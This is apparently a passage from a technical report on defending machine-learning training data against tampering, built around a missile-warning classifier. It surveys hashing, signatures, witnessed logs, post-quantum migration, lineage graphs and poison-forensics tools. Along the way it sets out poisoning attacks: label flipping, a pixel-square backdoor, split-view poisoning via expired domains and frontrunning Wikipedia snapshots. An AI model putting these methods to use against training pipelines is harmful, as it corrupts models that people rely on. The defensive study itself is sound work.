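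The unchanged accuracy is also strange. If the clean network recognised most trucks and the poisoned one missed nearly all of them, accuracy should have dropped by more than two points. Either the clean network already mistook many trucks for something other than cars, or the poisoned networks did better on other vehicles by luck. The number of trucks the clean network got right would settle this, but Dahme does not report it. The experiment supports the idea that a few dozen false labels can make a network miss nearly all of a rare class, but it used one small network and is a weak basis for any threshold.

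Dahme also tried a backdoor, adding a bright square of 12 by 12 pixels to the spectrograms of the 48 relabelled trucks. The network then misread 94.87% of test trucks with the square and the same share without it, because so many trucks had false labels that it largely stopped recognising them. An attacker who wants a warning classifier to miss one kind of launch only when a secret pattern appears may instead cause it to miss that kind every time, which a separate test on launches would reveal.

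Dahme's defence is a Merkle tree whose leaves combine the identifier, the label, and the hashes of the sound file and its spectrogram. The training program recomputes the root and aborts on a mismatch, and it did abort when given a manifest (a list of records and labels) with flipped labels. This follows from how hashes work, so the test shows little more than that the code runs. A table in the paper also lists hashes of the spectrogram files alone as detecting flipped labels, which can't be right for this attack because it leaves the spectrograms unchanged.

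The timing of the hash is a bigger concern. Dahme builds the tree after generating the spectrograms, but the attacker in the paper may have write access to the annotation files, which come earlier. If the attacker flips 48 labels before the tree is built, the root will match the false labels. Dahme also proposes that each stage sign its output before the next stage uses it, which would leave less opportunity for tampering but would not help if the annotator entered the false label.

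### The cost of checking

Engineers will be tempted to skip hashing if it slows training down. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) try to avoid that slowdown by hashing datasets and models on the same graphics processors (GPUs) that do the training. Ordinary hashing reads a file in sequence on the computer's main processor, which they report takes up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a language model of about 8.6 gigabytes.

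If each record in the warning dataset were 100 kilobytes, the dataset would total 100 gigabytes and take about five minutes to hash at that speed, so it would not need anything faster. GPU hashing is more useful to developers who check far larger datasets or repeat the check each time they load the data.

Gan and Ghodsi tested software that hashes and verifies data on a GPU, using a dataset of 50,000 small images and another of 40,000 short texts. The software performed these steps up to 180 times faster than a CPU for datasets and up to 269 times faster for models. Because loading and preparing the data also takes time, the complete data pipeline sped up by much less, at most 27 times for the images and 10 times for the texts. With small batches, checking took 41% of the pipeline's time for images and 76% for texts on the CPU, compared with 13% and 5% on the GPU.

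These gains depend on the hash function. The factor of 269 was for SHA-3, which ordinary processors compute slowly. Many processors have special instructions for SHA-256, and with that function the GPU was 1.1 to 30 times faster, depending on the model and method. The image dataset was also only about 150 megabytes, so the results are weak evidence of how the method performs on terabytes.

For datasets, Sentry uses a lattice hash instead of a Merkle tree. It hashes each record separately and adds the results. The order of addition does not matter, so Sentry can check records as they arrive in the shuffled order that training requires. It keeps a separate total for each supplier, so the warning developer could check the satellite operator's events and the contractor's simulations against different references.

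However, the total is complete only after the last record has arrived, so the developer discovers a mismatch after the model has already trained on the altered data and must discard that run. Dahme's program avoids this by checking the data before loading any of it. Gan and Ghodsi also describe the hash as covering the raw data, with the label stored beside it. As described, their check would miss a flipped label in the warning dataset, though a developer could fix this by hashing the label with the record.

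### Split-view poisoning

Large datasets gathered from the web are a difficult case for hashes because strangers control the source files. Publishers often distribute only a list of addresses and captions, for reasons of cost, privacy or copyright, and each user downloads the images. The maintainer and a later user may see different images at the same address. Carlini and colleagues used the term "split-view poisoning" for the attack that exploits this difference.

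When a website's owner lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the name and serve new images from the old addresses. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets and found that $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. The $60 and $1,000 figures in the May 2025 guidance come from this study, where $60 was the price of controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M.

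Carlini and colleagues tested whether so little control was enough. They replaced 1,000 of the roughly 400 million images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. In 60% of cases the model put a chosen picture in the class the attacker wanted. A second test, which aimed to make a safety filter mark a harmless picture as obscene, succeeded in more than 90% of cases. They could not alter the captions, so every poisoned image kept the caption the maintainer had published.

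The team also bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, but served no images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

Publishing a hash of each image prevents split-view poisoning, because users can hash each image they download and discard any that do not match. Two of the ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. After the team contacted the maintainers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes, and the team added a checking option to the most widely used download program. Three large datasets published after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

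For web data, the check also rejects files that have changed harmlessly. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The rest had changed, as images do when sites resize or re-encode them. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small visual changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match it. The warning developer avoids most of this problem by keeping its own copies, as long as it hashes files both before and after converting them to another format.

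### Two conditions

Published hashes stop split-view poisoning because the attacker cannot change the reference hash and the data was sound when the maintainer computed it. If either condition fails, the check can pass on poisoned data.

Someone who buys an expired domain can replace the image but not the hash in the maintainer's list, so a hash check would detect the change. A dishonest or hacked maintainer, however, could publish correct hashes of poisoned images. Carlini and colleagues state that they assume maintainers are honest. As a longer-term remedy, they suggest public logs, so that a maintainer could not quietly give different users different lists.

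The same weakness exists inside one organisation. Hash functions are public and use no secret key, so a storage administrator who can write to both the warning dataset and its reference root can flip a label, rebuild the tree in minutes and replace the root. Keeping the root somewhere the administrator can't change it, even if that is on paper in a safe, prevents this. The program that compares the roots needs similar protection, because anyone who can edit it can make it report a match.

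It is harder to ensure that the data was sound to begin with. Many language datasets use Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which for the English edition begin on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software copies articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate within about half an hour when it would reach a given page. An attacker could insert false text just before then, and the snapshot would keep it even if editors soon removed it from the live page. A hash of the snapshot offers no protection against this attack, which the team calls frontrunning poisoning, because the publisher hashes the false text along with everything else.

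They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in this way. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits, and based the estimates on past snapshots and how long editors took to undo changes. They expected limits on editing and bans on offending accounts to keep a real attacker well below these numbers. The May 2025 guidance repeats the 6.5% without that caveat.

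The defences against frontrunning give people more time to check the data before it is frozen. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back and apply corrections from trusted editors. According to Carlini and colleagues, lengthening the review window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors undo in time from 50% to 90%. Edits that look correct to a human reader would still get through. The NIST taxonomy gives the same order for datasets in general, with filtering first and integrity protection for the filtered data afterwards.

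More recent attacks do not need precise timing. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can plant text on other people's web pages through public discussion features such as comment sections. The researchers also developed a way to estimate how much of this text would remain in training data after crawling and filtering. The NSA and its partners had already noted that web crawls have no original, curated version to hash.

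*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested whether AI agents would use poisoned data by uploading altered copies of existing datasets, under pseudonyms, to public platforms such as GitHub and Kaggle. A downloaded copy would have the same hash as the uploaded file, so only a comparison with a hash from the original publisher would reveal the substitution.

The warning developer has a problem similar to Wikipedia's. If it adds new events to the dataset on the first of each month, an analyst who mislabels a launch the evening before can get the false label into the new root before a colleague checks it. Waiting a week between labelling and hashing would give colleagues time to check, but it would also delay training the classifier on new missiles by a week.

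## Digital signatures and append-only logs: who approved the data, and when?

A Merkle root shows whether the warning dataset has changed since the root was computed, but not who computed it. A digital signature links the root to the holder of a particular private key. An append-only log preserves the order in which signed roots and label changes arrived, so nobody can later insert one among earlier entries without detection.

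### Signing and verifying

A signer has two matching keys, which are very large numbers. The private key stays secret, and the public key goes to anyone who needs to check signatures. Signing and checking a root takes four steps:

1. The signer's software hashes the data.
2. It combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature.
3. The signer sends the data and the signature together.
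4. The recipient's software hashes the data it received and tests that hash against the signature with the public key. The test fails if anyone has changed the data or signed it with a different private key.

RSA, an older method still in wide use, can be illustrated with tiny numbers. The signer picks two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, 3. The private exponent is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. To sign a hash of 4, the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. The recipient computes 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so the signature passes. If someone has changed a label and the hash is now 5, the check fails.

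Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private exponent and sign any message. Real RSA keys are secure only while nobody can factor a number hundreds of digits long. Every signature method depends on some mathematical problem of this kind remaining hard to solve.

A public key does not identify its owner. An intruder could sign a false root with a new key and tell the training software that the key belongs to the chief analyst. To prevent this, a certificate authority checks the analyst's identity and signs a short statement, called a certificate, that a given public key belongs to that analyst until a given date. The training software then has to trust only the authority's key in advance, and the authority can revoke a certificate if the analyst leaves or loses the private key.

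A certificate links a key to a name, but the developer still has to decide what each named person may approve. In the warning example, the simulation contractor's key should be valid for signing a batch of simulated launches but not a label for a real one.

### The scheme in the May 2025 guidance

The NSA and its partners recommend signing the original data and requiring anyone who later revises it to sign the revision. The whole dataset should also be signed at ingestion, then stored in a signed, append-only database where feasible. If engineers permanently alter a record for augmentation, for example by cropping it, they should store the result as a new entry and document the change. The agencies also encourage organisations to use trusted certificate authorities.

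Suppose an analyst in the warning example corrects record 700,001 from "not a launch" to "launch". The database keeps the old entry and adds a new one with the record's identifier, the old and new labels, the reason for the change and the analyst's signature. Before the next training run, the software checks the signatures and rebuilds the dataset from the entries. The agencies say the developer should abort the training and audit the whole database for modifications if the database fails its check.

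They describe this as checking the database's certificate, which is imprecise. A certificate only links a key to a name, so it can be valid even when the data is corrupt. The software must also use the certified key to verify a signature over the current data. A certificate check can fail just because the certificate has expired, and a developer who ran a full audit each time that happened would soon be tempted to turn the check off.

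The agencies do not specify who should sign the original data. If the satellite operator signs each event before sending it, the warning developer can detect changes made in transit. If the developer is the first to sign, at ingestion, the signature covers only the data as it arrived. The agencies advise buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that their data is free of known compromised material. Such a certification does not cover undiscovered compromises, but it gives the developer a named party to pursue if a problem emerges later.

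### One million signatures or one

The developer could sign every record separately, or build a Merkle tree and sign its root. The choice affects storage and which attacks the signatures reveal.

ML-DSA-87, the signature method that the NSA has chosen for national security systems, produces signatures of 4,627 bytes. Signing a million records individually produces about 4.6 gigabytes of signatures, while signing one root requires only one signature. If the records average 100 kilobytes, the individual signatures add less than 5% to the dataset's size, and an ordinary processor could check them all in minutes. Storage is therefore a minor concern for sensor data, but in a dataset of short texts the signatures could take up more space than the records.

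Worse, separate signatures do not cover the set as a whole. An intruder who deletes the records of all 40 real launches of one missile type leaves 999,960 records, each with a valid signature. The intruder could also replace a record that an analyst has corrected with its old version, whose signature is still valid. A signed root reveals both changes.

The person who signs a single root approves a million records at once and has probably looked at very few of them. If a label turns out to be false, the signature identifies a data manager, not the analyst who assigned the label.

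The developer can get most of both benefits with little overhead. Suppose an analyst labels 200 events in a day. The labelling tool builds a small hash tree over the day's work, and the analyst signs its root once. Eight neighbouring hashes, or 384 bytes, then link any one label to that signature. A data manager signs the root of the whole dataset, which covers the daily trees too. The NSA's rules permit this approach, although they do not allow HashML-DSA, a variant that compresses the message as part of signing. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) explains that developers can get the same result by combining an approved hash function with ordinary ML-DSA-87.

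### Append-only logs

A data manager can sign one dataset root today, then sign a different one tomorrow and discard the first. An append-only log makes this visible. The log is a list of entries, such as label changes and dataset roots, with a Merkle tree built over them in order of arrival. Each time the log grows, its operator signs the new size and root, and readers keep a copy.

A consistency proof lets a reader confirm that the longer log contains the shorter one unchanged, without downloading all the entries. Suppose a log has six entries, whose hashes are *a* to *f*, and then grows to eight. Write *ab* for H(*a* ‖ *b*), and so on. The trees are:

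old root = H(*abcd* ‖ *ef*)

new root = H(*abcd* ‖ H(*ef* ‖ *gh*))

The operator sends three hashes: *abcd*, *ef* and *gh*. The reader combines the first two and compares the result with the old root saved earlier, then combines all three and compares that with the new root. If the operator has rewritten entry *b*, the hash *abcd* changes, so sending the new value fails the first check and sending the old value fails the second. For a log with a million entries, the proof is about a kilobyte.

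A consistency proof works only for a reader who kept an old root and asks for the comparison. It also does not stop the operator from keeping two logs. Suppose the operator adds the correct label for record 700,001 to the log that auditors read, and a false one to the log that the training software reads. The operator never rewrites an entry in either log, so every consistency proof passes for both audiences. The operator's signatures on two different roots for the same size of log would prove cheating, but only if somebody compared them.

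Independent witnesses can do this routinely. Each witness signs a new root only after checking that it is consistent with the last root that witness signed, and the training software rejects any root without enough witness signatures. With three witnesses and two signatures required, a pair of conflicting logs would need four signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both. In the warning example, the witnesses could be the command that operates the classifier, the satellite operator and the Pentagon's testing office. Classified logs cannot go on the public internet, but witnesses need only the roots and proofs, not the heat signatures.

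### Can one person still corrupt the data?

The NSA and its partners write that an append-only ledger of changes helps ensure that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". This holds for a storage administrator in the warning example, who has full control of the disks and can flip a label, but cannot produce the analyst's signature or alter a log root that other people have copied. The training software detects the mismatch and stops.

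An append-only log reveals tampering by its own operator only if there are witnesses, which the agencies do not mention. A developer who runs its own log and is the only one reading it could quickly rewrite the whole history and sign it again.

An append-only log protects training data against people who go around it, but people who use it as intended can still corrupt the data. An analyst entitled to change labels could enter a false one. The log would keep it permanently under the analyst's name, but it would look like any other correction until someone checked it against the heat signature. A simulation contractor could also distort the launches before the first entry. In both cases, they would leave a trail that investigators could follow.

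The agencies make one exception to the append-only rule, because developers may need to delete older material that is no longer relevant. A developer can delete the record, keep its log entry, and add a signed entry that gives the reason. Deletions need as much scrutiny as label changes, because removing 40 launches of a missile as "obsolete" would harm the classifier much as mislabelling them would.

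### Quantum-resistant signatures

A large enough quantum computer could forge RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the two main older families, by solving the mathematical problems they rely on. Nobody has publicly built one. The May 2025 guidance already recommends quantum-resistant signatures for training data, and the NSA requires them for national security systems by set dates.

The NSA's list of approved methods is the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). It specifies ML-DSA-87 for signatures of any kind, at every classification level. The security of ML-DSA-87 depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in very many dimensions. The suite also includes LMS and XMSS, two methods built from hash functions, but only for signing software and firmware. A signer using either method must never use the same part of a key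 twice, which is manageable for occasional software releases but awkward for analysts who sign labels every day.

An ML-DSA-87 signature is about 48 times as long as the 96-byte elliptic-curve signature it replaces. The extra length matters little for a single log root, but a good deal more for small messages from a sensor with a slow radio link.

According to Stern (2026), in *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, the NSA's general timeline requires new acquisitions for national security systems to be quantum-resistant from 2027. All equipment should support quantum-resistant cryptography by 2030, and all systems should have switched to it by 2031. The NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, published in October 2026, calls for older systems to be phased out by 2030. For federal agencies, a June 2026 executive order set a 2031 deadline for quantum-resistant signatures on the most important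 systems, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. They give 2035 as the date for completing the transition, but Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the order brought that date forward to 2030.

Whether the warning developer must follow these requirements depends on where the training data is stored. The warning system is a national security system, so products that protect it must use the suite. The NSA does not dictate algorithms for other systems, which may include a contractor's own data store.

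Stern, who leads the NSA's work on quantum resistance, points out that a partial switch to quantum-resistant methods helps encryption far more than it helps signatures. If 99% of devices have switched, about 98% of the connections between pairs of them are safe (0.99 × 0.99). Signatures don't benefit this way, because a forger needs only one identity that the network still accepts under the old method. If 49 of the developer's 50 analysts have new keys, a forger can still sign labels as the fiftieth. Stern concludes that organisations have to revoke the old credentials or let them expire. The Pentagon plans to set up the quantum-resistant root authority for its certificate system in 2027, so a developer who depends on that system cannot finish the switch before then.

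### The announcements of December 2026

Three announcements within a week made the switch look more urgent, and it is easy to read more into them than they contain.

On 30 November, Anthropic published research describing an attack that would run on a quantum computer and exploits the extra algebraic structure that makes the signature scheme ML-DSA efficient. Outside cryptographers who had seen the work two weeks earlier reviewed it in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that, at the sizes in use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are already out of practical reach. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest version of ML-DSA. However, the research shows that enlarging the scheme's basic building block would increase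 its security much more slowly than people had believed.

On 2 December, the NSA urged owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin note that in its accompanying guidance, the NSA tells operators to find and remove several unapproved methods without saying that anyone has broken them. The NSA also suggests larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet switch.

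On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA, and are unrelated to the lattice research.

None of this shows that anyone can forge a signature on a dataset today. The companies do not say whether the weaknesses concern signatures, encryption or both. They probably concern older public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves, because the recommended remedy is to adopt the post-quantum standards that replace them. They are unlikely to concern the hash functions behind Merkle trees. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company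 Cloudflare and had received a briefing, in which he warned about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". His warning is a planning assumption that no official source has confirmed.

Either way, the practical advice for the warning developer is to sign new roots with ML-DSA-87 and store them in a format that allows another method later. CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics so that a forger would have to break both. The NSA's rules make this harder for data than for software. The NSA has not approved SLH-DSA, NIST's general-purpose hash-based signature, for any use in national security systems, and it limits LMS and XMSS to software and firmware. A developer wanting a second, unrelated signature on a dataset would have to ask for an exception.

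### When old signatures become forgeable

A real launch recorded in 2015 may still be in a warning system's training set in 2040, with its 2015 signature. Anyone who can derive private keys from public ones by then could alter the record, backdate it and sign it with the 2015 analyst's key. The forged signature and the genuine one would both pass verification. The NSA calls this threat "Trust Now, Forge Later".

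The simplest remedy is to sign the records again before the old signature method fails. An archivist verifies the old signatures, builds a Merkle tree over the records with their signatures and certificates, and signs the root with ML-DSA-87. One new signature can therefore cover a million records. The original analysts don't need to be available, because the archivist attests only that their signatures were valid on the day of the check.

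A trusted timestamp provides independent evidence of the date. The developer sends a hash to an outside service, which signs the hash together with the current time. If a timestamp from January 2027 covers the 2015 signature, a forger working in 2033 would also have to produce a 2027 timestamp for the altered version. The service must use a quantum-resistant signature, or the forger could fake the timestamp. The developer also has to renew the timestamp before that signature method weakens.

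An append-only log offers similar protection but depends less on signatures. If witnesses copied a log root in 2027 and stored it safely, a forger who can fake every signature in the archive still cannot make an altered record match that root without breaking the hash function.

All these remedies protect the data only as it stands on the day of re-signing. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses they found have always existed and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. If a foreign intelligence service found the same weaknesses earlier and used them on the archive, re-signing would give its forgeries new, valid signatures. The developer should therefore compare old records with copies held elsewhere, such as the satellite operator's archive, before signing them again.

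### Valid signatures on false data

Someone who steals a private key can forge valid signatures without breaking the cryptography. The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010, used drivers signed with the keys of two Taiwanese hardware companies, and Windows accepted them. Keeping keys in hardware tokens that never release them makes theft harder, but an intruder who controls an analyst's computer may still get the token to sign.

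A stolen key also casts doubt on signatures dated before the theft. Suppose the developer learns in June that someone stole an analyst's key in March. The thief could have signed a label change in April and dated it January. Without independent evidence of time, the developer has to distrust everything that key ever signed. With a witnessed log, the developer knows that this thief could not have made the entries logged before March, and the software can list all the later ones for review.

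A signer can also approve something other than what they saw. If an intruder has altered the labelling tool, it may display "launch" but submit "not a launch" for signature. An honest analyst with a secure key would then produce a valid signature on a label they did not choose. Showing analysts a sample of their signed labels on a separate machine would catch this if it happened often, but probably not if it happened 40 times in a year.

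An authorised signer can still lie. A signature makes it hard for a corrupt analyst to deny having entered a false label, which may deter some people, but it does not show that the label is false. To find that out, a second person has to look at the same event.

### Transfers between classified networks

Military data often has to cross between networks with different classification levels. For example, the satellite operator may hold events on a secret network while the developer trains on a less sensitive one. Files usually pass between the two through a guard, a system that inspects each file and can block or rewrite it. To keep out malware and stop leaks, a guard may convert a file to a simpler format, remove metadata or round off precise values.

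Any of these changes alters the bytes, so the satellite operator's signature no longer matches. To the developer, a file that the guard has properly cleaned looks the same as one that somebody has tampered with. Even if the guard leaves the file unchanged, it may remove the signature, because random-looking data can hide a message. The developer might also be unable to check the signer's certificate, because networks at different levels may use separate certificate authorities.

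The usual solution is for the guard to verify the original signature, make its changes and sign the result, with a statement linking the hash of the incoming file to the hash of the outgoing one. The developer then has to trust the guard and everyone who can reconfigure it, since an insider with that access could alter every event in transit under a valid signature. Keeping the signed originals on the secret side limits the damage, because an auditor with clearance can rerun the conversion and compare the hashes. This works only if the conversion produces exactly the same output every time.

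The satellite operator could instead sign only the measurements, as a fixed list of numbers, and not the whole file. That signature stays valid if the file format changes, but fails if the guard rounds even one value.

### Content credentials

Content credentials are signed statements of origin attached to photographs and other media. They can record who made a file, with what device, and what edits followed. A camera that supports them hashes the image when it is taken and signs the hash together with details such as the time. An editing program that supports them adds its own signed entry, which refers to the earlier one. Someone who opens the picture later can check the chain back to the camera.

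The NSA and its partners recommend content credentials for tracking the origin of media and other data, but only as context that helps people judge authenticity. The credentials cannot establish that content is true. If someone photographs a screen showing a fabricated missile launch, the camera will correctly sign the image, because it is a genuine photograph of a screen. A staged infrared event would likewise reach the warning developer with a valid credential.

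Missing credentials also prove little, because many websites and programs remove them and most older images never had any. A developer who rejected every record without credentials would lose most of the archive. Credentials are better suited to separating kinds of data. For instance, a signed entry marking the 1979 training tape as an exercise could have prevented that year's false alarm if the computer had checked for such an entry before displaying anything.

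## Lineage records: from sensor to trained model

A signed log can show that an analyst corrected the label of record 700,001 in March, but not which models had already learned from the old label. To find those models, the warning developer needs lineage records, which link the label to every dataset that contained it and each dataset to the training runs that used it. Lineage records are most useful as graphs, in which arrows connect files, people and processing steps, because software can follow the arrows in either direction.

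### The PROV model

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a general vocabulary for lineage graphs made up of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing in a fixed state, such as a file, a label or a trained model. An activity, such as calibration or training, takes place over time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity.

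The graph for record 700,001, a real launch, looks like this, with one row for each activity.

| Activity | Entities it used | Entity it generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | None | Raw sensor file | Satellite operator |
| Calibration | Raw sensor file, calibration table | Calibrated file | Operator's calibration program |
| Cropping | Calibrated file | Heat signature 700,001 | Data engineer's script |
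| Labelling | Heat signature 700,001 | Label "launch" | Analyst |
| Assembly | The signature, its label and 999,999 other pairs | Dataset version 12 | Data manager |
| Training | Dataset version 12, training code, settings, random seed | Model 12 | Training engineer |

In PROV, the training run "used" dataset version 12, model 12 "was generated by" the training run, and the run "was associated with" an engineer. These relations point back in time, from a result to its source. When a script does the work, PROV can also record that it "acted on behalf of" the person who ran it.

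PROV does not require hashes. If the graph identifies the calibrated file only by name, someone can swap the file without changing the graph, so the developer should identify each entity by its hash. The developer should also keep the graph in an append-only log, or an insider could rewrite it.

The calibration table is easy to overlook. It converts a sensor's raw readings, which drift as the sensor ages, into brightness. A wrong table distorts every event calibrated with it, and a developer whose lineage graph starts at the heat signature cannot list those events.

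Stored variants of a record also belong in the graph, because the NSA and its partners want every lasting change kept as a new, documented entry. Twenty variants of each of the 2,000 real launches would add 40,000 entries, each with arrows to its parent launch and the augmentation script. Many training programs instead generate variants during training and discard them. The rule does not cover those, so the graph needs the script's version and random seed, from which anyone can regenerate the same variants.

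The same rule preserves label history. When an analyst corrects the label on record 700,001, the graph gains a second label, and dataset version 12 still points to the first. If the labelling tool overwrote the old label, the graph would falsely show that model 12 was trained on the corrected one.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, recommends logging filtering steps as well as modifications, so that investigators can find the step that poisoned the data. Nothing downstream points to the records a filter deletes, so the filter's log entry should list them.

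A graph this detailed needs only about 5 gigabytes for a million records, at ten items per record and 500 bytes per item. That is a twentieth of the space that the heat signatures would need. Making sure that every step writes its entry takes more work.

### Tracing forward from a bad source

Suppose the developer learns that one batch of 5,000 simulated launches used the wrong burn time for a missile. Software traces everything derived from the batch and finds dataset versions 9 to 12, models 9 to 12, and a second classifier that another team made by continuing to train model 10. The developer can withdraw all five models and go back to model 8, which predates the batch.

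Without a graph, people would probably miss the second classifier, since its own training data may contain none of the bad launches. The NSA and its partners warn that inaccurate material can compromise the models trained on it and any models built on those.

A forward search shows which models were trained on a batch, but not whether the batch harmed them. The 5,000 launches are about 5% of the simulated ones, and model 12 may have learned the missile's burn time well enough from other batches. A commander could reasonably keep model 12 running while engineers retrain it without the batch and compare the two versions. Deleting the batch from storage does not change models already trained on it.

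Some connections are easy to leave out of the graph. If the labelling tool shows analysts model 10's prediction before they decide, model 10's errors can pass into new labels, and the graph shows this only if the tool records the prediction as an input to the label. The search also covers only the developer's own organisation. Another office that bought the same simulations has its own graph or none, so the developer would have to send it the hashes of the bad launches.

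### Tracing backward from a wrong output

Suppose model 12 dismisses a real launch. The arrows lead back from the model to the training run, to dataset version 12 and to all 1,000,000 records, because training used every one. People who investigate computer break-ins call this dependency explosion. The developer needs a way to estimate which records caused the error.

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, work that the NIST taxonomy cites, built a tool for this. It takes the model, the full training set, the input that the model got wrong and the wrong answer. It then proceeds by elimination:

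1. For each training record, calculate how the model's last layer would have to change to "unlearn" the record, meaning to give every class an equal probability for it. Records with similar results had similar effects on the model.
2. Split the records into two clusters according to these results.
3. Make a copy of the model and train it briefly to forget one cluster while keeping its answers on everything else.
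4. Give the copy the input that caused the error. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the forgotten cluster was innocent, so set it aside.
5. Split what remains and repeat, until no innocent cluster is left to remove.

The test in step 4 separated the clusters clearly. In one backdoor experiment, the average loss on the wrong answer was 0.09 (a probability of about 91%). Forgetting a clean cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, while forgetting a poisoned one raised it to 6.91 (about 0.1%).

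Shan and colleagues tested the tool on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 wrong outputs for each. The datasets ranged from 762 photographs of faces to 2.6 million, and included 600,000 malware records. At least 98.4% of the records that the tool flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. Each search took between 2 and 209 minutes on one machine. An older technique, the influence function, scored below 69% on a small image dataset and had not finished after 15 days on ImageNet, which, at 1.28 million images, is close in size to the warning dataset.

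The poisoned records that the tool missed mostly did little harm. In one attack, removing only those records before training lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for removing an equally large random set of poisoned records. Attackers who knew about the tool could disguise their records as harmless ones, but the better the disguise, the less often the attack worked.

These results would probably not carry over fully to the warning example. The three attacks that changed labels poisoned 10% of the training set by default, a share 2,500 times larger than forty mislabelled launches would be. The method also assumes that poisoning caused the error, but a classifier can miss a launch because it is not very good. Finally, somebody has to know that a launch took place, so if an attacker has hidden one missile type from the classifier, the method cannot help until another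 sensor detects the missile.

If it works anyway and flags 39 of the 40 records, the developer can use the lineage graph again to look for an ancestor that the 39 share, such as a calibration table, a script or an analyst's account. If five analysts shared the work equally and all 39 labels came from one account, that is strong evidence against the account, though someone may have stolen it. If one analyst labels every launch of that missile type, the pattern is no evidence against the account. Shan and colleagues aim for high precision because false positives could lead to false accusations.

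Other methods give each training record a score instead of sorting records into groups. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) introduced TracIn, which uses snapshots of the model saved during training:

influence of *z* on *z′* = Σ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, *z*) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, *z′*)

Here *z* is a training record, *z′* is the missed launch with the wrong answer attached, wᵢ is a saved snapshot, ηᵢ is the size of the training steps at that point, and ∇ℓ is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss. The product is positive when learning *z* also pushed the model towards the wrong answer on *z′*. A record's influence on itself can help find mislabelled data, because a false label disagrees with the labels of similar records and the model has to learn it separately. A correctly labelled launch of a rare missile may stand out in the same way, so a person still has to check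 the flagged records.

The same idea has since spread to other training methods. *Attributing Data for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) adapted influence estimates to models whose training favours parameters that tolerate small changes, and traced misclassified images to the training images that contributed most to the errors. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied federated learning, in which each participant keeps its own data and sends only model updates. Their method starts from a wrong output and identifies the participants who poisoned the model. If allies trained a warning classifier together without pooling their satellite data, this might be the only kind of backward tracing available to them. The published tests used standard benchmarks, so it is unknown how well any of these methods work on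 infrared events.

Banerjee and Aarne call data auditing, including attribution, significantly underdeveloped. They think auditing is easier when the defender already knows what bad behaviour to look for. The developer is in that position after a missed launch.

### Did the model really learn from the recorded data?

A lineage entry such as "training run used dataset version 12" is only as reliable as whoever wrote it. An engineer could train a model on a copy with 40 altered labels and log the hash of the clean version. The logged hash would match the clean dataset in storage, so checking it would not reveal that the model was trained on the altered copy.

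The obvious way to check a lineage record is to retrain from the recorded data, code, settings and random seed, then compare the result with the original model. The two usually differ slightly because processors add numbers in parallel, the order can vary from run to run, and different orders round differently. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe this hardware noise as irreducible, so a checker has to accept a rerun that is close to the original. A change to the dataset could go undetected if its effect is small enough to fall within that tolerance. Engineers can, however, remove much of the noise by forcing a fixed order of operations, which usually slows training.

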